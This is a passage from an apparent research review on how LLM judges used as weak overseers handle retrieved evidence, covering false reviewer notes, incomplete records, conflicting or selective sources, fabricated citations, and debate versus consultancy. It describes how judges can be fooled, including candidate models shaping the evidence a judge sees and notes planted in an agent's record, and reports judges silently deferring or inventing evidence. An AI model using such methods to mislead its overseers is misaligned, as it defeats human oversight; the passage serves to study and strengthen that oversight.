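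Six judges decided whether single ideas were novel, first from memory and then with the abstracts of five related papers. On the set with generated ideas, retrieval changed their scores (the average of F1 for novel and non-novel ideas) by −2.0 to +5.2 points out of 100. When judges instead chose the more novel of two ideas, retrieval helped only some of them, and the largest significant gain was 16 points.

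Better searching didn't solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and stronger model than the six judges, run unlimited web searches for papers from before the submission deadline. It scored 78, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 11 points higher with just the five abstracts, at a tenth of the cost.

Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which retrieval had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had correctly called an idea novel because it combined two concepts. After reading a separate paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing concepts. In another, the judge had correctly described an idea as a broad mix of known parts, then called it novel because none of the retrieved papers contained the same mix. The papers in both cases were relevant and presumably accurate, but the judge didn't weigh them consistently.

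The judges' sensitivity to wording supports this explanation. GPT-5.4 judged the same pairs of ideas under two prompts. In one, it was told that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and had to identify which was which. In the other, it had to identify the novel idea with no mention of reviewers. Its verdicts differed on 56% of the pairs. If the question's wording can change that many verdicts, adding five abstracts is unlikely to make them reliable.

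### When a record leaves something out

In the tests so far, the judge had trouble understanding the evidence. A test of outdated citations is harder to classify, because the judges could often draw the right conclusion from the texts but stopped reporting it when an incomplete record pointed to a different one.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, to test an LLM judge. In 2008, for example, RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 as the standard for sending email, so an answer that cites RFC 2821 for a later date is wrong. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, but no sentence that mentioned the replacement, so it had to infer the replacement by comparing them.

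In some runs, the judge also saw a line from a record of document replacements. With a correct record, four judges each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, though a simple lookup in the same record would have caught all of them. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the entries, so the record listed the old document as "in force" for 24 of the citations. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

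| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Adding the record made every judge worse on these citations, and most of the misses came without comment. The same thing happened when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half, and even when the line said only that no replacement was recorded, which was true.

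The judges' behavior is partly defensible, because nothing in the prompt suggested that the record was incomplete, and relying on it prevented mistakes elsewhere. In 48 other cases, a newer document had updated an older one without replacing it. The judges wrongly called the older one replaced in six to nine of these cases when they had only the texts, compared with zero to four when they also had a correct record. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught documents that had been replaced, but they also made these false alarms again. The warning seems to have switched them from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without making them better at weighing the two.

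Even when judges worked from the texts alone, they may have compared them fairly superficially. When the old and new documents had nearly identical titles, each judge caught between 29 and 33 of the 33 outdated citations. When the titles differed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma only 2. This could be a problem for contracts, because an amendment may not resemble the original as closely as two versions of a standard often resemble each other.

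Shah and colleagues say they can't tell why the judges followed the record. In a follow-up, they gave the judges the option to report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 citations, so it had noticed the conflict in many of the cases it had previously passed without comment. The other three judges used the option at most three times each. They may not have noticed the conflict, or they may have resolved it in the record's favor without mentioning it.

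### Setting aside a correct finding

To separate the two failures, researchers need to see what a judge concluded before it gave its verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) did this with judges that could run code, query databases, open files or search the web to check an AI agent's work. The researchers added a false note saying a domain expert had already reviewed the work. They present the note as a way to measure confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, rather than as an attack. Judges in real use often see similar information, such as a human reviewer's comment or a label from a cheaper first check.

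The judges, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, checked about 980 attempts at tasks from five datasets. Three of the datasets were the database, file and deep web search tasks from AJ-Bench, the collection of agents' records discussed earlier. The other two covered terminal work and software repair. A program or answer key supplied the true result of each attempt.

Each judge checked every attempt three times without a note, and the majority result was its normal verdict. It then checked the attempt three more times with a note that contradicted this verdict. If the judge had passed the work, the note said the expert had confidently determined that some requirements were unmet, and if it had failed the work, the note said that all were met. A harmful flip is a correct verdict that became wrong with the note. The table shows harmful flips as a share of each judge's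 correct verdicts.

| Tasks | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| Files | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Deep web search | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Terminal | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
| Software repair | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| All | 38% | 11% | 24% | 28% |

Brown and colleagues summarize the result as up to 40% of correct verdicts being overturned, which is close to the overall rate for Opus. Individual results ranged from 3% to 77%, but the highest figure is based on only 47 verdicts. Some of the lowest rates may be partly random variation, since a judge's verdict can change between runs even without a note.

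High accuracy without the note didn't protect a judge from being misled by it. Opus was the most accurate of the four judges without the note, at 76%, but its accuracy would fall to 47%, the lowest of the four, if the note appeared only where it contradicted a correct verdict. Sonnet's would fall only from 75% to 67%. Sonnet may have had an advantage, however, because it produced the terminal and software attempts, and models tend to favor their own work.

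The note usually led judges to reject good work more often than to approve bad work. On the web search tasks, for example, false notes that the work had failed overturned 53% of correct approvals, while false notes that it had succeeded overturned 14% of correct rejections. Software repair was the exception, with 21% of correct approvals and 36% of correct rejections overturned. False notes of success still led judges to approve bad work on all five datasets, at rates from 5% to 36%.

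### How the judges went wrong

Brown and colleagues had three models compare each judge's work with and without the note, and sort the harmful flips into three types:

- **Over-trust:** the judge investigated about as well as before and reached the same correct conclusion, but changed its verdict to match the note.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invented evidence, or a requirement that the task didn't contain, to justify the new verdict.
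- **Under-investigation:** the judge searched less well than before and stopped at the first sign that the note was right.

In a clear published example of over-trust, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the expert's note, the judge counted the rows, inspected some of them and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it ran similar checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but marked the work as failed because it deferred to the expert.

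In an example of hallucination, a judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then decided that the agent must have worked in the wrong folder, although the judge's own check showed that the folder was right. In an example of under-investigation, an agent had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees but instead analyzed a made-up table of 12. The judge noticed this when it counted the rows in the real tables, but when given a note that the work was complete, it looked only at the small table and scored the work 95 out of 100.

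Over-trust accounted for 75% of harmful flips for Opus (called Opus 4.6 in parts of the paper) and 67% for Sonnet, so these judges had usually found the right answer before they gave the wrong one. The two open-weight judges, Qwen and GPT-OSS, had more of the other two types, in which the judge never finds the right answer or makes up a reason to abandon it.

The models' sorting was imperfect, but it probably didn't overstate how common over-trust was. Three people independently classified 97 of the flips, and the models matched their majority view on 74% of them. The people classified 73% as over-trust and nine as hallucination, while the models classified 26 as hallucination.

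However, some cases of over-trust involved evidence that left room for interpretation. In one, an agent listed a Chinese fiddle as a "huqin" although the museum's page called it an "erhu", a type of huqin. The judge accepted this without the note but rejected it with the note, applying a stricter standard to the same facts. This is still bias, but it is less plainly irrational than failing a database transfer that the judge has just confirmed.

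### Whether looking harder helps

The more steps the open-weight judges took, the less often the note overturned a correct verdict, with correlations of −0.27 for GPT-OSS and −0.12 for Qwen. This roughly fits the explanation that judges defer to the note because they don't check enough. The Claude judges don't fit it, since the note overturned correct verdicts more often when they took more steps, with correlations of +0.21 for Opus and +0.23 for Sonnet.

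These correlations are weak, and the judges were not assigned a number of steps, so the results don't show that extra work made the Claude judges more biased. Difficult cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt. Still, the results fit the pattern of errors. More checking can help a judge find the decisive evidence, but it does little for a judge that has already found it and then defers to someone else.

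The wording of the note strongly affected the judge's marking. In a separate test with Sonnet, the judge marked which types of error a failed attempt contained, and Brown and colleagues measured how many of the remaining types it added after reading a note. It added 46–65% of them when the note asserted that the errors were present, but 22–24% when the note only asked it to check. It added 80% when the note attributed the claim to a domain expert and 38% when the note attributed it to another AI judge, and "definitely" had almost three times the effect of "possibly". Authority and confidence may influence judges in the same way in a debate, where a judge may treat a critic's speech as testimony. Confirmation bias also affects people who search for evidence.

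Even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the work and thought it might be incomplete overturned 8% of correct verdicts, compared with 26% for the confident expert's note.

### Reducing the bias

Brown and colleagues tried four defenses on Sonnet. In these runs, the note overturned 18% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, compared with 11% in the main test, and corrected 30% of its wrong ones.

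| Defense | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Cite evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Written guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check of verdicts that fail the work | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning reduced the bias most but didn't remove it. It would probably work less well in practice, because the people who wrote it knew what kind of note to expect. Making the judge cite evidence barely helped, which isn't surprising if the judge already has the right evidence and can cite it while ruling the other way.

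Losing the corrections matters less than it appears, because the note led to a useful new check in only about a third of the corrected verdicts across the four judges. In one of these, a web page was blocked, and the note prompted the judge to find an archived copy that showed a claim was false. In 29% of the corrections, the judge adopted the note's verdict and happened to be right, and in the rest it reinterpreted evidence it already had. Ideally, a warning would make the judge treat an earlier verdict as a reason to look again but not as evidence, which none of the four defenses achieved.

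A developer can avoid part of the problem by not showing the judge earlier verdicts, but any claims in the agent's own record would remain. When Brown and colleagues placed a note in the agent's turns, it had a little over half the effect it had in the judge's main instructions. That note claimed that the work contained errors, so the test doesn't measure how easily an agent could persuade a judge to approve its work.

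### Three requirements for a weak overseer

A weak overseer needs access to decisive evidence, the ability to understand it, and the willingness to stand by what it finds. Search provides only the first. In the simple model of accuracy from the first section, the other two are both part of *u*. Let *c* be the chance that the judge draws the right conclusion from decisive evidence and *s* the chance that it then stands by it. If every misreading and every reversal produces a wrong verdict, then

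*u* = *c* · *s*

The made-up judge in that section found decisive evidence in 80% of cases and read it correctly 90% of the time, so its accuracy was 83%. That assumed *s* = 1. If a false note overturned its correct findings as often as it overturned Sonnet's, its accuracy would be about 75%. At Opus's rate, its accuracy would be about 56%, lower than the 60% it scored from memory without a note. This is a bad case because the note always contradicts a correct finding. A judge working from memory would probably defer to such a note too.

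The three requirements also call for separate tests. Comparing how a judge performs with its own search results and with evidence chosen by an expert shows how much it loses through poor access. If it still makes mistakes with the expert's evidence and a neutral prompt, the problem is comprehension, and using a stronger judge or giving it less work to judge at once may help. Adding a false verdict to the same prompt shows whether the judge stands by its findings. A developer who skipped the last test would have picked Opus 4.7 as the best of the four judges.

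## What happens when the evidence is false, conflicting or one-sided?

A judge can read its evidence correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion because the pages it retrieved are false, contradict one another or leave something out. Such evidence can be worse than none, since a judge that finds nothing has a reason to abstain. The difficulty depends largely on whether the judge could notice the problem from the text. A page about the wrong subject is usually easy to spot, and two pages that contradict each other reveal a dispute. But accurate pages that all favor one side can look exactly like good evidence.

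### Irrelevant pages

Kumar and colleagues found that irrelevant pages do little harm to a judge that also has the right source. If the judge has only irrelevant pages, the correct verdict is that the evidence is insufficient. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested whether four current models reach that verdict when they can label a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. Human annotators had found the evidence insufficient for 35 claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC, but the models still called 9–29% of them supported or refuted. They did the same for 38–48% of 50 such claims from a second dataset.

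Pages that look relevant but prove little are more dangerous, or at least were for older models. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that gave opposite answers to contentious questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph for each side and recorded which answer it gave. Adding scientific references to a paragraph, or rewriting it in a more neutral tone, either had little effect or made the model less likely to choose that paragraph's answer. The model was much more likely to choose a paragraph's answer when the paragraph was edited to be more obviously relevant to the question, even though its content stayed almost the same.

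The models included Llama 2 and GPT-4, so this result is now mainly of historical interest. They saw no web addresses or dates and were told to use only the text, so they had little information about credibility. Wan and colleagues separately asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, and the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs won. A judge's stated trust in a page may therefore be a poor guide to how much the page affects its verdict.

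### Sources that honestly disagree

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which searches returned contradictory evidence for a quarter of questions, even when the questions were unambiguous.

Some contradictions disappear on closer reading. Wan and colleagues give the example of whether coral snakes live in Africa. According to one page, they do, while another places them in the southern United States. Both are right, because the first page covers Old World coral snakes and the second covers a New World kind. A judge that picks whichever page looks more relevant could easily miss this.

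Other disagreements are real, and the judge should report those as conflicts. Xu's main test used 150 AVeriTeC claims that annotators had labelled as having conflicting evidence. The judge saw the evidence for both sides. Its instructions described when to use the "conflicting" label, told it not to pick a side in those cases and gave three worked examples. The table shows how often each judge picked a side anyway. It also shows the results of two variations, one with a much shorter prompt and one in which the judge first listed the evidence for each side.

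| Judge | Detailed instructions | Brief label definitions only | Detailed instructions, after listing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% |

Xu calls this error Cherry-pick Override. More searching wouldn't fix it because the judge already has both sides.

Better instructions helped a lot, but Xu's tables imply that the detailed prompt also raised, by 2 to 15 percentage points, the share of clear-cut claims that judges called "conflicting". One passage in the paper describes this change as a decrease. Listing the evidence first had a similar drawback for GPT-5.6 Terra. It prevented 17 one-sided verdicts but added 11 false "conflicting" labels, so the main change was that the judge used the label more often.

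Two of the judges often recognized the conflict when asked about it directly. In a new session, Xu gave each judge the same claim and evidence, and asked only whether the evidence pointed both ways. GPT-5.6 Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45, each time quoting evidence for both sides. The other two judges did not answer this question reliably enough to draw a conclusion. Terra and Sonnet may have picked a side despite seeing the conflict, much as some judges deferred to a false reviewer's note after finding the right answer. But the question drew attention to the conflict, so we can't be sure that they had noticed it when they gave their verdicts.

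Some of these one-sided verdicts may also be reasonable. One claim in the dataset is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence is that they don't in healthy people, with a caveat about prolonged N95 use by patients with lung disease. Three older judges voting together called the claim refuted, and many people would agree, but the dataset's label is "conflicting". Two people reviewed 20 claims for Xu, and there were none that both considered truly conflicting. The percentages in the table therefore measure disagreement with the dataset's labels, and the true error rates could be much lower.

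### Citations that lend authority without support

A citation can affect a model's response even if the model can't see what the cited work says. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real and fabricated citations to true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each citation gave only an author, a publication and a year. Seven models responded to the claims with and without citations, and another model with the correct labels marked the responses.

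Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim made every model deny the claim more often. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22 for Llama 3.1 8B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 15 and GPT 5.4 mini at 20. Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims for six of the seven models, by 3 to 16 points. The publication's prestige made no consistent difference. An invented paper in a minor journal had about the same effect as one in *Nature*.

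When the citation was fabricated, the Llama, Claude and GPT models made more errors on true claims and 7 to 14 points fewer on false ones, which suggests that the citation made them more inclined to reject any claim, true or false. An overseer with this bias would reject more good answers but accept fewer bad ones. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini did worse on both kinds of claim, so the citation seems to have distracted them. Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure to reason under pressure from authority, but deference to authority doesn't explain the results well, because a model that deferred to the citation should have accepted more of the true claims.

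In an earlier test, adding references did not fool a judge. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, added references to a chatbot's answers and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with another model's answers. One version listed references on the general topic at the end of each answer, while the other spread references more closely matched to the question through the text. The chatbot's score fell by 48–49%, and the judge often described the references as unnecessary.

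The two experiments measured different things. Feuer and colleagues' judge chose the better of two long answers to general requests, many of which needed no references, and there was no correct answer to compare with its choice. It may have penalized the references as clutter without considering whether they supported anything. Khurana and colleagues' models responded to a single claim with a brief mention of a source, and were scored on whether they got the facts right. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because models in both experiments often responded less favorably to a text once it had citations.

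Neither experiment tested the case that matters most for oversight, in which a wrong answer has impressive citations and the right answer has none. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) created 500 such pairs from TruthfulQA by adding fabricated studies and scholarly wording to the wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 79% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71% and Gemma 4 26B 51%, which is no better than chance. The main results don't include scores for the same pairs without citations, so it is unclear how many of the errors the citations caused. Still, a judge that picks a wrong answer backed by invented studies over a plain correct one in a fifth of cases would be a poor check on a model that invents papers.

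### Evidence that is true but selective

A set of documents can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose a judge is checking a candidate model's claim that a new way to manage memory makes small devices faster. Of the twelve teams that have tested the method, three found that it made devices faster and nine found no improvement. The judge's search returns only the three favorable reports, all accurate and from reputable laboratories.

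Suppose also that a test finds an improvement 80% of the time if the method works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, and that the judge starts out thinking the two are equally likely. Each favorable result then multiplies the odds that the method works by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each unfavorable result divides them by 4. What the judge should conclude depends on how the reports were chosen:

| What the judge knows | Odds that the method works | Probability |
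|---|---|---|
| Three reports, which it assumes are a random sample | 4³ = 64 to 1 | 98% |
| Someone picked three favorable reports out of twelve | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| All twelve results | 4³/4⁹, or 1 to 4,096 | 0.02% |

In the second row, the reports are much weaker evidence because they would often exist even if the method were useless. With twelve tests, the chance that at least three find an improvement is 44% if the method is useless and nearly 100% if it works. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the odds of 2.3 to 1. The judge in the first row has understood the same three reports perfectly, but it is almost certain of a claim that the full record nearly rules out.

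The reports can be one-sided even if nobody chose them dishonestly. A judge that takes its search terms from the candidate's answer might search for "Marwick memory method faster devices" and mostly find pages that use those words. Laboratories may also be less likely to publish tests that found no effect.

This is harder than Xu's test, where the judge could see both sides. Here the documents agree, and nothing in them shows that other documents exist. The judge has to suspect that something is missing and search for it, such as failed tests or a register of all tests. Even searching did not reliably help the search agents that started from a wrong hypothesis.

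### Evidence written to mislead

Texts written to mislead can reverse the verdicts of fact-checkers that rely on retrieved evidence, according to *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026). Ordinary mistakes on the web are accidental, so many are implausible or easy to check. Someone who wants to deceive a judge can avoid those weaknesses and combine false statements with true but selective ones.

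Possible defences include giving more weight to reliable sources, looking for independent confirmation, reporting conflicts, warning the judge about bias and letting it abstain. Most of the measurements below come from ordinary web pages or answers with added citations, so they probably overstate how well these defences would work against a determined opponent.

### Weighing and counting sources

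Giving more weight to reliable sources requires a way to measure reliability. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 3,996 web pages that 12 AI and search systems had cited or returned for 100 queries. The model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Three concern the content: relevance, factual accuracy and neutrality. The other five are freshness, layout, the website's reputation, and how openly the page identifies its author and its owner. GPT-5's sources scored highest overall.

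The scorer was only moderately accurate. On 45 pages that two graduate students had also graded, its average error ranged from 0.37 points for factual accuracy to 0.91 for freshness. Jin and colleagues apparently used the same 45 pages to choose the examples in the scorer's prompt, so its errors on new pages may be larger. One of the researchers works for the company whose search tool came third in the ranking.

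More basically, good sources don't guarantee a good verdict. The three reports on Marwick's method would score well on all eight qualities. When Liu and colleagues had a model assess how trustworthy its documents were before revising its answers to TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%, or about one extra correct answer in 600. This was a quick trial with one small model, and a better method might do more, but the result doesn't suggest that models can easily weigh sources when simply asked to.

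Independent confirmation is more useful in principle. Three favorable tests gave odds of 64 to 1 in the example above because three teams had worked separately. If all three pages had repeated one team's result, the odds would be only 4 to 1, or 80%. A judge that counted pages instead of the separate tests behind them would then be far too confident.

Models seem to be swayed by repetition. Khurana and colleagues cite research by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred information from established institutions, but repetition by less credible sources could reverse that preference. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. When reminded that its sources conflicted, the model changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative pages said that chewing gum was illegal.

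To count origins, the judge has to trace each page to the study, record or witness it relies on. Many pages don't name their source, and a weak judge may not recognize that two pages are rewritten versions of the same press release. Tracing also wouldn't help with selective evidence, since the three teams that tested Marwick's method were independent.

### Reporting the conflict

A judge can also report that its sources disagree instead of choosing between them. Many fact-checking systems can't do this because they may count a claim as supported if any document supports it. Liu and colleagues compare each claim with each document separately and report a conflict if at least one document supports the claim and another contradicts it. On 2,293 test cases, their method found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. However, it requires many comparisons, such as 200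 for an answer with 20 claims and 10 documents.

Getting a model to act on the conflict is harder. Liu and colleagues gave models contradictory documents and asked for short reports. In GPT-5.4-Mini's reports, 51% of claims took a position that some documents supported and others contradicted. Detailed instructions to hedge and mention disagreements reduced the share only to 50%, and for Qwen3-32B the same instructions raised it from 54% to 56%. The scoring may be partly responsible, because "A found this, but B found that" can count as two one-sided claims.

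Telling a model exactly where its evidence conflicted worked better. Four models revised their TruthfulQA answers after this feedback, and their accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. General instructions to consider the evidence carefully produced some of that gain, so the specific feedback added only 0.8 to 2.2 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite benefited most. On questions with detected conflicts, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

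Xu tested a simpler approach with a panel of three older judges. Under majority voting, the panel picked a side on 19% of the claims with conflicting evidence. In about half of those cases, one judge had declined to pick a side and the other two outvoted it. Letting a single "conflicting" verdict override the others reduced the rate to 10%, but it also lowered the panel's accuracy on clear-cut claims from 78% to 67%. That might be a good trade if the main goal is to avoid false acceptances, though it would leave more cases for somebody else to decide.

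### Warning the judge and letting it abstain

Yin and colleagues tried two ways to reduce judges' bias toward answers with fabricated citations. The first described the bias in the prompt before the judge compared the answers. The second, which they call self-debiasing, had the judge review its first decision for bias and then decide again.

| Judge | No defence | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
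| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 91% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 83% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 75% | 66% |

The warning seems very effective, but the test can't show whether judges became better at weighing citations. The fabricated citations were always in the wrong answer, so a judge that chose the answer without citations would have scored 100%. A useful test would include correct answers with genuine citations, since an overseer that distrusts all citations would penalize candidate models for citing sources.

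Self-debiasing fixed only 28 of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 errors, while the warning fixed 62. In typical failures, the judge's review identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still concluded that the decision was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. The review also worked less well, with 81% accuracy, when the prompt covered bias in general without describing the one being tested. Part of the benefit therefore depended on knowing in advance what kind of bias to look for.

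Abstaining requires less knowledge of what might go wrong. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, July 2026) tested a fact-checking agent that could search the web and scholarly papers, run code, and answer "uncertain" if the evidence was too weak. It abstained on 6 of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the rest.

Abstaining did not reduce the number of errors. The same model with ordinary web search and no option to abstain was right on 97.9% of all 95 claims. It made two errors, the same number as the system that abstained, which gave six fewer answers. The claims were also too easy to test search or abstention well, since the model was right on 96.8% of them from memory.

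Yang considers the six abstentions a sign of caution because five were on claims that relied mainly on ordinary web pages, which the agent ranked below academic papers and official documents. But most of the claims overall relied on such pages, so this pattern is weak evidence that the agent could recognize unreliable sources. A larger set of claims with known flaws in their evidence would show whether the agent abstains when it should.

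Misleading evidence is a particular problem for abstention because the judge can still be confident. When Xu's older panel picked a side despite conflicting evidence, its average confidence was 0.90, compared with 0.93 for its correct verdicts on clear-cut claims. A confidence threshold strict enough to block most of those one-sided verdicts would block many correct ones too. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would be 98% confident after reading the three selected reports on Marwick's method if it assumed they were a random sample.

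### When the candidate model influences the evidence

A candidate model has several ordinary ways to affect what its judge reads. Its wording may determine the search terms, and its answer may include citations or quotations for the judge to check. If the candidate is an agent, it may also have written the files and records that the judge inspects. This influence is more dangerous than unrelated errors on the web because it makes misleading evidence more likely when the candidate is wrong.

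Suppose a judge checks 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. It sees misleading evidence in 100 cases and gives the wrong verdict in all of them, but it judges the other 900 correctly. Misleading evidence from a noisy web might affect right and wrong answers equally, while misleading evidence from the candidate might appear only with wrong answers.

| Source of the misleading evidence | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | False acceptance rate |
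|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy web | 80 | 20 | 90% | 10% |
| Candidate model | 0 | 100 | 90% | 50% |

The judge's accuracy is the same in both cases, but the false acceptance rate is five times as high when the candidate influences the evidence. A developer who measured the judge on ordinary web searches would not see this increase.

The candidate can mislead the judge without intending to. If it gives a wrong answer because it relied on a bad page, it may honestly cite that page, and the judge will then find apparent support for the error. The page counts as a second source only if the judge found it independently of the candidate's citation.

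The other defences also weaken. A candidate that argues for one answer can select accurate pages from excellent sources, so weighing sources doesn't help. If those pages all agree, there is no conflict to report. Thresholds for abstaining may also fail if a developer set them using ordinary searches.

A developer can keep some of the evidence outside the candidate's control. The judge can write its first query from the question alone, as SAGE does, open the full document behind a quotation, or consult records that the candidate can't edit. These steps limit the candidate's influence, but the judge must still decide where to look, which is difficult for a judge with little knowledge of the subject.

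## Who should choose the evidence: the judge, the judged model or two opponents?

A judge that can't tell where to look, or can't read everything it finds, may have to let another party choose its evidence. The judged model often has the most knowledge of the subject, but it has an incentive to leave out evidence against its own answer. In a debate, an opponent defends a different answer, so it has an incentive to show the judge what the judged model left out.

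Judges generally do better with evidence from two opponents than from one advocate, and better still when they can read the source themselves. Much of debate's early success came from debaters showing the judge passages from a text the judge couldn't otherwise see. In newer experiments where nothing is hidden from the judge, debate helps some judges and not others, and the ones it helps tend to check the debaters' claims.

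### Judging a story without reading it

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, created a capability gap by letting expert models read a story that was hidden from the judge. The stories were science fiction, several thousand words long, and each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. The judge saw only the question, the two answers and what the experts told it.

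Two copies of the same expert debated for three rounds. In consultancy, the judge could question a single expert, which had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Transcripts in both formats were limited to 900 words, so debate judges didn't get more to read. The experts could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations.

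The table shows how often judges picked the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo was both the expert and the model judge, so the two differed only in access to the story.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

For GPT-4-Turbo, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between having no help and reading the story. Khan and colleagues didn't give people the full story, but readers in an earlier study answered 89% of similar questions correctly. GPT-4-Turbo is long out of date, so the order of the results is more informative than the percentages.

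The human judges also had a fairly good sense of when they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and human accuracy on them was 94%. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, especially after consultancy, so its confidence was much less useful for deciding when to abstain.

Khan and colleagues read all 161 cases in which a person chose the wrong answer and found different problems in consultancy and debate. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from an expert defending the wrong answer. The expert quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that disproved it. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether the expert is hiding it or it doesn't exist.

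In 67% of the debate errors, the expert with the correct answer chose its quotations badly, often when the story contained a decisive one. Debate therefore shifts the job of finding decisive evidence from the judge to the experts, but the result still depends on how well they do it.

### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

Khan and colleagues made the experts more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument. Another model, which hadn't read the story, kept the version most likely to convince the judge. As the experts became more persuasive, judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancies.

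The result for consultancy follows from how the experiment measures accuracy. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts from a consultant and *e* its false acceptance rate. Since the consultant defends the wrong answer half of the time,

accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *e*)

If persuasion raises *a* from 90% to 94% and *e* from 60% to 76%, accuracy falls from 65% to 59%. Accuracy would be 50% if a consultant could always convince the judge. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made their models good at arguing for correct answers, so arguments for wrong answers had more room to improve.

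In debate, both sides become more persuasive, so the result depends on the difference between them. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If *E*_C is the rating of the expert defending the correct answer and *E*_W the rating of its opponent, then

P(judge picks the correct answer) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_W − *E*_C)/400))

An advantage of 100 points gives 64% accuracy and 200 points gives 76%, however high the two ratings are. In the experiment, this advantage was larger for the more persuasive models. One likely reason is that a story contains more passages that support the correct answer, so an expert that gets better at finding quotations gains more when it argues for that answer.

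This may not be true of other subjects. Kenton and colleagues repeated the analysis on a wider range of tasks and found that stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy only slightly. On questions with no hidden text, the advantage of defending the correct answer did not clearly grow as debaters got stronger. Both studies used models trained to be honest, and such models might argue less well for wrong answers than a model trained to win.

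### Genuine quotations can still mislead

A verified quotation is authentic but may still be selective. Suppose a report says that Ilse Marwick's method made small devices a third faster, but only when no other software was running. An expert can quote just the first half of that sentence, and the program will verify it. An opponent can quote the second half, but if neither of them does, the judge would have to open the report to find the condition.

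Quotation checking worked especially well in the story experiment because the story's text determines the correct answer to every question about it. On the web, a program can confirm that a page contains a quoted sentence even if the sentence is false. Both opponents may quote accurately from unreliable pages, and the judge still has to decide which page to believe.

The checks were still useful, because without them an expert could have made up a different story in which its answer was correct. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, judges became less accurate in both debate and consultancy. But judges sometimes believed, despite their instructions, quotations the program had marked as unverified.

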